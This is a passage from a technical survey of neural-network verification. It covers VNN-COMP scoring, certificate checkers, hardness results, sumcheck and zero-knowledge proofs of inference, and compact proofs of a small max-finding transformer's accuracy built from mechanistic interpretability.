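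This makes a small checker more valuable. One checker could accept certificates from vibecheck, α,β-CROWN and future tools, and nobody would have to read the solvers' code. It would also reduce reliance on software that users can't read. PyRAT, which came third, is closed-source, and both leading tools use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, for some of their work.

Vibecheck would be hard to certify as it stands, because the certificate format would have to cover at least six techniques, including linear bounds, integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. The Lean checker in TorchLean handles linear bounds but has no clear way to record the splits on hidden units that the best tools depend on for hard instances. An AI could presumably write the code that exports certificates too, and a mistake in that code would do little harm, since the checker would reject the faulty certificate.

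### When a counterexample counts

The 2026 rule described in the previous section covers counterexamples that rounding may have invalidated. Suppose a specification is violated when some output y is at least 1, and one tool submits a counterexample while a rival reports "holds". If the judges' computer calculates y = 0.99995 for the submitted input, the first tool gets its points and the rival keeps its points. If the computer calculates y as 1 or more, the rival loses 150 points.

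The organisers adopted this rule after scoring the 2025 competition twice. They had noticed that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives one set of results with no tolerance and another with a tolerance of one millionth. The change raised SobolBox's number of wrong answers from 55 to 437.

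The judges' software also rounds, so it can't determine what the network would do in exact arithmetic or on another machine. Another approach is to verify the code that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 verification problems written in C that specify both the network and its rounding. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGGNet16.

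### Progress since 2025, and the distance to language models

In 2025 seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 instances. It solved 3,164 in 2026, but the increase doesn't measure progress because the benchmarks changed, and the organisers have not yet introduced a fixed set for comparing years. NeuralSAT's entries list the same version of the code in both years, which makes it an unplanned baseline. It solved 95% as many instances as α,β-CROWN in 2025 and 83% as many in 2026. If the listing is correct, either α,β-CROWN improved or the new benchmarks suited it better.

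The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16, but their numbers of inputs and attention layers are a bigger obstacle. If each token's vector has 4,000 numbers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives the model four million inputs. The models also have dozens of attention layers, compared with two or three in the competition's vision transformers. Work on such models has begun. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers that Ladner and colleagues cite, aims to compute bounds for large GPT models.

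The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition gets to language models. They could screen messages to a chatbot, for instance by recognising when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies a 30-number version of that vector. For each sentence, the benchmark includes the smallest box that contains the vectors of a collection of rephrasings. α,β-CROWN proved that the small network classifies every point correctly in 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and found counterexamples in the other 662. The 418 proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT, so a new rephrasing could still produce a vector outside the box.

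## How short a certificate can be

The certificate for the two-unit function g fitted in a table with two rows, while Marabou's proofs for the collision-avoidance networks were still very long after trimming. Results in complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, limit how far a prover can shrink such proofs. A certificate is *short* if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube, so one that doubles in length with every extra unit isn't short. Checking time must also grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, because a weak verifier can't do exponential work.

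### A logic puzzle inside a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced Marabou's predecessor and argued that finding an input that violates a ReLU network's specification is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve SAT, the problem behind the proof logs described earlier, because any list of clauses can be encoded as a network.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark does this. Take the four clauses from the earlier example of a proof log: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The network has inputs x and y between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and one hidden unit for each clause:

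ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU(y − x)

ReLU(x − y)

ReLU(x + y − 1)

If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit returns 1 when its clause fails and 0 when it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 only if no clause fails.

The first output also reaches 1 at x = y = ½, where all four units return 0. The network therefore has two more hidden units for each variable, which for x are ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). The first minus the second equals x up to ½ and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The second output is the sum of these differences over all the variables. An input violates the specification if it makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, and the inputs that do so are exactly the solutions to the clauses. In general, v variables and c clauses give a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, so this network has 2 inputs and 8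 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude values like ½ by requiring

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for some small ε. But as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out, every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, so x = y = ½ would have counted as a solution to four clauses that have none. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof. They also filled a gap in the other half, which hadn't shown that a violating input can always be written with reasonably few digits. The theorem survived, and they strengthened it. The problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values.

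*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that such networks can stay hard to verify even when slight random noise keeps their weights from lining up exactly. The proof encodes m clauses in a network whose largest output is at least m/60 above a threshold if all the clauses can hold together, and at least m/60 below it if a tenth or more must fail. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight changes the right answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), or about 1 in 3,000 for 64 clauses. A verifier that was always right, and fast on average for every network with this noise, could therefore solve SAT quickly with the help of random numbers, which most researchers believe is impossible. The theorem limits how fast a verifier can be, but doesn't directly limit how short a certificate can be.

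### Hard in general, easy for some networks

The four clauses have no solution, so the safety claim about the network built from them is true. If every true claim of this kind had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable list of clauses would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, some true safety claims have no short certificate in any format.

But this applies to the worst cases. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, some with up to 100 variables and as many as five clauses per variable. If simple bounds settle whether each unit is on or off for all but ten units, a proof needs at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and Gokavarapu's result about Farkas vectors keeps the evidence for each case short. Sälzer and Lange similarly note that a verifier can handle networks with a limited number of ReLUs in polynomial time, however many inputs they have.

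Developers can also choose which network they certify. If certified training makes interval bounds tight enough to prove the claim on their own, the certificate can be empty, because the checker can recalculate the bounds in one pass. The benchmark with the 30-second limit in the 2026 competition tests this strategy. According to Ladner and colleagues, all its networks have seven layers of 250 ReLU units, but their developers trained some normally and others with two methods meant to make verification easier. This is consistent with the theory's worst-case results, because developers don't have to deploy a worst-case network. Certified training usually lowers accuracy, as it did for the image classifiers in the previous section.

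### Why test cases make poor certificates

One possible certificate is a well-chosen list of test cases, since developers usually check a network by testing it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, work out how long the list would have to be. They fix a target function and a class of candidate networks. A list of inputs with their correct outputs is a certificate if every candidate that gets the whole list right also agrees with the target on all other inputs. The checker knows which class the network belongs to but can't see its weights.

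One theorem concerns threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a function of n bits can be computed by such a circuit with s gates and some fixed depth of at least 2. If the candidates are all the circuits of that depth with up to s + 1 gates, the certificate must include all 2ⁿ possible inputs as examples. This is because the extra gate can detect one particular input and force the wrong output there, which gives a different faulty circuit for each input, and each example exposes only one of them. Among circuits with s gates, at least one function has a certificate of polynomial length (when s is polynomial in n and n is large enough), so allowing one more gate can increase the certificate's length exponentially.

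The same bound holds for transformers if the class allows one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in each position's vector. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bits, that the arithmetic has limited precision, and that attention averages equally over the highest-scoring positions instead of using softmax. Tolerating a fixed share of errors makes polynomial-length certificates possible again, but a 1% error rate on a 100-bit function still allows about 10²⁸ errors.

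Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit numbers. All of them passed checks on thousands of sums and on every version of those sums with one bit changed, but ten models made mistakes on a larger test set. No two of these models failed on the same input, so exposing them all takes at least ten examples, and ten well-chosen ones are enough. A tester who picked examples at random would need 3,010,601, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. With 12-bit numbers, 44 of 150 models made mistakes.

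Access to the weights changes the problem. Here is one circuit that recognises whether z = a + b, where a and b have n bits each:

First gate: output 1 if a + b − z ≥ 1

Second gate: output 1 if a + b − z − 2ⁿ⁺¹ · (first gate) ≥ 0

If a + b is greater than z, the first gate outputs 1, which makes the second gate's sum negative because a + b is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹. If a + b is less than z, the first gate outputs 0 and the second gate's sum is again negative. The second gate therefore outputs 1 exactly when z = a + b. This argument covers every input and hardly gets longer as n grows. If a third gate changed the output for one value of a, it would be visible in the weights and the argument would no longer hold.

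A checker that can read the weights handles one network instead of a whole class, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that access to intermediate computations might help, and that training may produce a narrower range of networks than their theorem allows for.

### A checker that asks questions

All the certificates described so far are fixed pieces of data. In an *interactive proof*, the checker sends the prover random challenges and tests the replies. The prover can always get a true claim accepted, but a false claim is accepted only with small probability. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and defines such proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

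The sumcheck protocol proves that a polynomial's values at all 0/1 inputs add up to a stated total. Take

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

and do all the arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the prover claims a total of 4. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up the values for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 but leaves x₁ open. It sends s₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 4 = 4.
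2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and calculates s₁(5) = 20. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends s₂(X) = g(5, X) = 5 + 10X. The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 5 + 15 = 20.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and calculates s₂(3) = 35. It then works out g(5, 3) = 5 + 30 = 35 for itself and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 6. The checker accepts only formulas of the form a + bX, and the values at 0 and 1 must now add up to 6, so the prover can't send 4X. If it sends 6X, the challenge 5 gives 30, although the true sum is 20. The prover then has to send another false formula, such as 5 + 20X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 30. The challenge 3 gives 65, but g(5, 3) is 35, so the checker rejects the claim. Two different formulas of this form agree on at most one of the 101 possible challenges,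 so the prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected in each round, or less than 2% overall. Practical systems reduce this chance by using a far larger modulus.

The checker could have added up the four values itself with only two variables. With 100 variables, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values to add, but the protocol would take only 100 rounds, and the checker would still evaluate the polynomial at one point.

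This protocol avoids the limit on short certificates. The number of solutions to a list of clauses can be written as a sum of this kind, so the claim that the clauses have no solution becomes the claim that the sum is 0 (with a modulus too large for a nonzero count to wrap round to 0). Every true safety claim about a ReLU network therefore has an interactive proof that a weak verifier can check quickly. However, the prover may need exponential time to work out its replies, and no real solver or AI system can do that for large, hard cases. The protocol is therefore more useful for sums that the prover can compute in practice, such as those in a network's matrix multiplications.

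### Short proofs of long computations

An interactive proof convinces only someone who trusts that the challenges were random. The prover can make a proof that anyone can check later by deriving each challenge from a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of the messages so far that the prover can't easily control. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that this method, the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, depends on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. A prover with enough computing power could forge such a proof, so cryptographers call it an *argument*. A *succinct* argument is much shorter than the computation it certifies, and a *zero-knowledge* proof also hides private data, such as the network's weights.

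In principle, a prover can shorten any certificate that it has the resources to check. It runs the checker on the long proof tree and publishes a succinct argument that the checker accepted the tree. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) cites earlier systems that prove unsatisfiability results and Lean theorems in zero knowledge. The prover still has to find the long proof and process all of it.

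Most such work on neural networks instead proves that a particular network returned a particular output for a particular input. The table gives some recent figures for such proofs on language models. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and *ZKTorch* (2025) each report on their own system. The zkGPT figure comes from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), and the zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

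| Model | Parameters | System | Proving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | Jolt Atlas | 14 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | ZKTorch | 599 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | zkGPT | under 25 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | zkLLM | 388 | 2.4 |

The machines differed (Jolt Atlas ran on a laptop), so the times are only roughly comparable. The zkLLM proof is only 183 kilobytes for a model with 7 billion weights. *zkComposer* (2026) splits the GPT-2 proof by layer and produces the parts in parallel, which makes it 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT. Checking takes about 0.3 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much lighter protocol that opens only the activations along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes.

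*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies these methods to proofs of training, which are meant to show that a developer trained a model as stated. For a challenge of 512 tokens, the estimated proving time rises from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking always takes less than half a second. Some of these times are interpolated from smaller measurements. In models with slightly over a billion parameters, the sumchecks for the linear layers took only 4 to 6 seconds. Softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time, so attention is computationally demanding here, as it was for the verifiers.

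Weak verifiers can check such proofs, but producing one for every answer is still too slow for a busy chatbot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the current systems early-stage infrastructure.

A short proof of this kind need not explain anything. A prover could run a small network on every possible input, count the correct answers, and publish a succinct argument that it did so. The argument would establish a global property of the network, but a reader would learn nothing about why the network works. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives an extreme example, in which someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could make experts statistically certain that the proof exists without revealing anything about it except an upper bound on its length. A certificate's length can therefore measure understanding only when the certificate has to spell out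 its reasoning.

### Proving one answer

Certificates about weights also differ from proofs that a single answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, proposes *self-proving models*. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes these as models that demonstrate the correctness of their outputs to a fixed verifier. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people specify this verifier by hand, and it queries the model about each answer as the model produces it.

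Suppose a model is asked to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3 as evidence. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must therefore also divide 6, so none is larger than 6. The checker does not use the model's weights, so the developers can retrain the model without changing the checker.

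If the model had answered 3, it could not have supplied valid evidence for that answer. But a succinct argument that the model returned 3 would still pass its own check, because it proves only that the model produced the answer.

A self-proving model needs a new proof for every answer, so it only suits tasks whose answers can be proved. A greatest common divisor can be proved correct, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. A model that proved its last million answers may also fail on the next one. The checker would reject the bad answer, which is good enough for a calculation that someone can repeat by other means. In a collision-avoidance system, however, a rejected answer could leave the pilot without advice when it is most needed, so a certificate about the weights, obtained before takeoff, is better.

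## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from an explanation of its weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer and used the resulting explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. They call such proofs *compact* because a good explanation should make a proof much shorter than one that checks every case. Marabou and α,β-CROWN search for proofs without using an explanation of how the network works, and their proofs usually cover a limited region of inputs.

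The transformer takes four numbers from 0 to 63, each a single token, and has to output the largest. It has a single attention step, no feed-forward layers, and about 8,300 weights, and it represents each token as a vector of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. The models' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

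### How the models find the largest number

The model gives its answer at the last position, so only the attention from that position matters. A token's attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number it represents. Each increase of 1 raises the score by about 1.24, and since softmax takes exponentials, a number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as a number one smaller.

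In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, the 40 gets about 98% of the attention. If we change the 37 to 39, the 40's share falls to about 77%.

The model then copies whatever it attends to. For example, attending to a 40 raises the score of the answer "40" more than the score of any other number. This fails for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain only such numbers.

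The output also depends slightly on the order of the tokens, which makes small changes to the attention scores, and on a direct path from the last token to the output that bypasses attention. Removing the effect of order on the attention scores left the average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%.

### A program and a theorem

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program C and a theorem Q. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number. The theorem states that this number is never too high:

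For all weights M, C(M) ≤ the average accuracy of the model with weights M

If C returns 0.95 for a trained model, Q implies that the model is right on at least 95% of sequences. The complete proof consists of Q and a record of C's run on the model. The weights alone take up far more space than Q, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

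C is therefore a checker, and Q is the proof of its soundness. Someone proves Q once and can then run C on any number of models. Gross and colleagues studied one model closely and applied the same programs to the other 150. Marabou's checker is more general because it accepts proofs about any ReLU network, while each C works for only one architecture and task. If a model with that architecture and task had learned a different algorithm, C would still return a valid bound, but probably a very low one.

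The explanation is built into the program C, so each new explanation needs a new program and a new theorem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) instead describes the method with a program V(θ, E) that takes both the weights θ and the explanation E as input. If someone proved such a program sound for every E, anyone could submit an explanation and nobody would have to trust it.

No computer has checked Q. The paper proves it in ordinary mathematical prose, with parts of the shorter proofs only outlined, and doesn't include the records of C's runs. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, that he and his coauthors wrote C in PyTorch and proved Q with pen and paper, though both could be done in a proof assistant. Q is also about exact real numbers, while C runs in floating-point arithmetic. The paper describes what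 proof would close this gap but leaves it for later. The trusted base therefore includes the written proof, the Python code, PyTorch and the assumption that rounding doesn't matter.

Nobody seems to have published a formal version of Q since then, but writing one should now be much easier. For *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about what attention can compute. AI agents then wrote the Lean proofs, which the researchers edited for readability. The researchers also put considerable effort into stating the problem precisely. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean versions of its two main theorems and argues that self-contained results about toy models, which would include Q, should increasingly come with machine-checked proofs.

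### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The simplest choice for C is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and count the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of the weights. It takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations, or about a minute and a half according to Gross. But every additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

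The next proof is called *cubic* because its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Gross told Filan that it needs only one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error.

Take the sequence 10, 37, 50, 22. The largest number is 50, the last is 22, and the 10 and 37 can only distract the model. The cubic proof doesn't check this sequence. It checks 10, 10, 50, 22 and 37, 37, 50, 22, allowing for the worst order of the first three numbers. If the model answers 50 in both cases, it also answers 50 for the original sequence. This is because attention calculates a weighted average, and an average of two distractions can't be worse than the worse of the two. (The full argument is longer because replacing a token also changes the weights.)

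C therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number, one distracting number and how many times the distracting number appears, which leaves about 179,000 cases. C also calculates its tables once and reuses them, so the whole run takes about 2²⁵ operations. This is four million times fewer than brute force needs, and brute force could check only four sequences with that many operations.

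The average bound is 95.31%, 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. The gap exists because C uses the worst case for each of several small effects separately, even when those worst cases can't all occur for the same sequence.

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences, some with numbers up to 127. These are the results for numbers up to 63:

| Numbers in the sequence | Brute force, operations | Cubic proof, operations | Cubic proof, bound |
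|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

Random testing would estimate average accuracy better than a proof and with little effort, so a proof is worth the trouble only if it offers something else. If we test a model on 100,000 random sequences, the chance that the result overstates its accuracy by more than one percentage point is about 2 in a billion, regardless of sequence length.

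The cubic proof has the advantage of identifying the sequences it covers. The model is certain to be right on all of them, including any that an adversary might pick, and someone can examine the list of unproved cases. Gross and colleagues point out that this also gives a lower bound on accuracy for any other mix of inputs, if each case is counted according to how often it occurs in that mix. The bound may be much lower if the new mix favours the unproved cases.

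### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

Researchers usually test an explanation by *ablation*, which means disabling the parts of the network that supposedly don't matter. They might set those parts to zero, to their average values or to values from another input.

A proof can't rely on such a test, because the unexplained parts aren't zero in the actual model. C instead gives them the values that would reduce the model's accuracy most, within limits it can establish. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*, or worst-case ablation. For example, deleting the effect of token order on attention did no harm on average, but C must treat the order as always favouring the wrong number.

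The worst case matters much more in the *sub-cubic* proofs, which use too few operations to check every combination of largest, last and distracting number. They treat all distracting numbers far enough below the largest as a single group.

This works because attention falls quickly as numbers get further below the largest. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 over any other. A distracting number that got as much attention as the largest would typically add about 43 to some wrong answer's score. If it is one below the largest, it gets less than a third as much attention and adds about 13, which is still enough to outweigh the lead. At three below it adds about 1.1, and at four below about 0.3.

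C reads the required gap for each case from a table, and it is usually between 1 and 5. About 6.9% of all sequences have a distracting number inside the gap, and C counts these as wrong. The simplest way of finding the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the prover does that work. C only checks that the model is right at the gaps it receives. Q holds for any table of gaps, so a poor choice can weaken the result but can't make it false, as with the slopes in a certificate for linear bounds.

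### The mean+diff trick

C also has to compare the right answer with every wrong one. The right answer's lead over a wrong answer is the sum of two parts. The part from attention depends on the largest number and the wrong answer, and the part from the direct path depends mainly on the last number and the wrong answer. Finding the smallest lead for every pair of largest and last numbers would again require checking 64³ combinations.

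Here is a made-up example with one largest number, two possible last numbers and two wrong answers, A and B:

| Contribution to the lead | Over A | Over B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 2 |
| Direct path, if the last number is 10 | −7 | 0 |
| Direct path, if the last number is 20 | −5 | 4 |
| Direct path, average | −6 | 2 |

If the last number is 10, the lead is 9 − 7 = 2 over A and 2 + 0 = 2 over B, so the model is right. A quick way to bound the lead is to add the smallest entry in each row, which gives 2 − 7 = −5. This bound is too low to prove the model is right because it combines the attention entry for B with the direct-path entry for A.

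The *mean+diff trick* adds the average row to the attention row before taking the smallest entry. The sums are 9 − 6 = 3 for A and 2 + 2 = 4 for B, so the smallest is 3. The trick then adds the smallest difference between the actual row and the average. When the last number is 10, the differences are −1 and −2, so the bound is 3 − 2 = 1. This is below the true lead of 2, but the proof only requires a positive bound. When the last number is 20, the bound is 3 + 1 = 4, which equals the true lead.

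There are 64 possible last numbers, but C calculates the average row only once and never handles more than two of the three variables at a time. This works well only if the rows are similar, meaning that the last number has little effect on the direct path. The trained models have this property, which is part of the explanation. If they didn't, the bound would still be valid but could be worse than the quick bound.

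In the sub-cubic proof, the trick doubles the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% and adds very little work.

### Measuring how much a proof explains

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies altogether: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. Some variants save work by replacing the table of attention scores or the direct path with a simpler approximation and bounding the error. This table shows averages over the 151 models:

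| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the attention error | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

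*Unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values that a proof takes from the model without explaining them. Brute force treats the model as a black box that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ sequences, so 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values are unexplained. The cubic proof splits the model into three 64 by 64 tables and two 64 by 4 tables. It explains how the tables work together but not their entries, which leaves about 12,800 values, or roughly 2¹⁴, unexplained.

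Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer values unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that compact proofs require understanding. This follows partly from the definition, since a proof with fewer unexplained values leaves less to check. The difference between brute force and the cubic proof is still impressive, because one fact about attention removed nearly all of the unexplained values.

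Shorter proofs also have looser bounds, so more understanding goes with worse bounds across all 102 strategies. Gross and colleagues compare this to file compression, where compressing a file more usually loses more detail. Comparing proofs of the same length is a fairer test of whether understanding helps than the overall trend, which seems to suggest that it doesn't.

For that comparison, they measured how closely each model fits the explanation. If the attention score depended only on the size of the number, apart from some scaling for the last token, the table of scores would be *rank one*, meaning every entry is the product of one value for its row and one for its column. The real tables are close to rank one, with the strongest rank-one component on average about 620 times as large as the next.

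Among the 151 models, those that fit the explanation better also got tighter bounds from the same kind of proof, but the effect is modest. Even for the kind of proof where it is clearest, fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound between models, and a difference of one standard deviation in fit changes the bound by less than three percentage points. By comparison, the mean+diff trick, which depends on a fact that holds for all the models, improved the bound by 35 points.

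Gross and colleagues say that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the models, though failed attempts showed where understanding was missing. For instance, they could not find a shortcut for the part of the model that copies numbers because they didn't know how its weights pack 64 numbers into 32 dimensions. Later work applies the method to networks that learn group operations, where it can help decide between competing explanations.

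### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle is that parts of the model seem to have no structure to explain. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest components from each, the leftovers looked like random noise. The shortest proofs have to show, without multiplying the four tables together, that these leftovers don't matter.

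What matters is how far the leftovers can shift one token's score relative to another's. In the closely studied model, the largest shift is 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftovers are equivalent to about a quarter of a step between neighbouring numbers. They are harmless, but the cheaper ways of bounding them give much larger results:

| Method | Largest possible shift | Equivalent steps |
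|---|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best bound without multiplying all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each table can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one table at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the tables | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, C can't rule out that the model attends more to a 37 than to a 50. Using this bound instead of 5.67 lowers the accuracy C can prove for this model from 63.5% to 29.3%. A bound of 390 steps is useless because there are only 64 numbers.

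These bounds grow so quickly because they are calculated as if no terms cancel. Each entry in the product of two tables is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are about the same size and have random signs, most cancel, and the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large as one term. In the worst case, they all have the same sign, and the sum is 32 times as large as one term. The worst case is therefore about 5.7 times the typical size after one multiplication and about 180 times after three.

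Someone who understood why the errors cancel could prove a better bound, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could follow for why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

In some variants of the sub-cubic proof, these losses bring the accuracy bound close to zero. Two of them have an average bound of 0.00034%, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are probably the sequences that repeat a single number from 7 to 63 four times, where attention can't go to the wrong number.

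Filan asked why C shouldn't just multiply the tables out, which takes far less work than running the model on every input. Gross agreed that this is feasible, even for large models, as long as there are only multiplications. But most networks have ReLUs or similar functions between the multiplications, so a proof has to account for how the errors might switch each unit on or off. The proof may then be no shorter than one that runs the network on all the data.

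### Proofs for larger models

Gross and colleagues wrote every C and Q by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, outlines a way to construct such proofs automatically. A *crosscoder* is a separate network that researchers train to describe a model's activations in all its layers as combinations of a few *features*, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. The proof would treat the crosscoder's description as perfect and then bound its error. It could process the features one at a time, of which there are far fewer than inputs.

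The proof works only if the features don't affect each other much, because at each unit it keeps the strongest feature and treats the others as error. One test used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of a unit's total input from the features. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 80%, but made its descriptions about 20% less accurate.

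They still couldn't prove anything useful about the whole model, and the bounds were meaningful only within single feed-forward layers. Each layer's error bound is the previous layer's bound multiplied by the most the layer can magnify a difference, plus a new error, so the bounds grow much as they did with the four tables. BlockCert's certificates for language models have the same problem.

In 2025 Gross told Filan that he didn't expect compact proofs about the models that companies deploy unless developers retrain those models to make them provable. Without retraining, he expected at most a proof that runs the model on nearly all the data and merges a few almost identical cases. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up if developers are willing to change the model, though he expected it to be very difficult.

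Retraining could remove noise that does nothing. But some of what is noise for one part of a network is useful information for another, so developers can't set it all to zero. They would have to arrange it systematically enough that a proof could bound the overlap with little computation. Another option is to give up worst-case guarantees for the noise. Gross was interested in checking a random sample of entries in the product of the leftover matrices, and the Alignment Research Center, which funded the 2024 paper, works on replacing proofs with estimates.

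Gross also wanted AI systems to write the proofs. If researchers ask an AI for a machine-checkable proof instead of an explanation in words, they can score it by its length and how tight its bound is, and the AI can't improve its score by being persuasive. Gross admitted that people might learn nothing from reading such a proof. He hoped that a very short proof could be translated into terms people understand, since it would at least show that a short explanation exists.

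At the time, he thought that the leading models could almost write routine proofs about software and that most of the remaining work was engineering. AI systems have since gone further. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about attention, which AI agents formalised in Lean. Writing Q for a given explanation is therefore probably no longer the bottleneck. A better prover might also find patterns in the leftovers that people missed, but if the errors cancel only by chance, there may be no short proof to find.

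For high-stakes systems, Gross preferred to avoid proofs about large networks where possible. He suggested having an AI write ordinary code for the task and proving that code correct. If only a network could do the task, he would simplify it and work out how it operates, then have an AI write a program from scratch on the same principles. That program wouldn't contain the random leftovers from training, so a proof wouldn't have to bound them.

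## Using proofs to compare explanations of group-operation networks

In 2023, two teams reverse-engineered the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and disagreed about how it works, though both had supporting experiments. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared their explanations by trying to turn them into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy.

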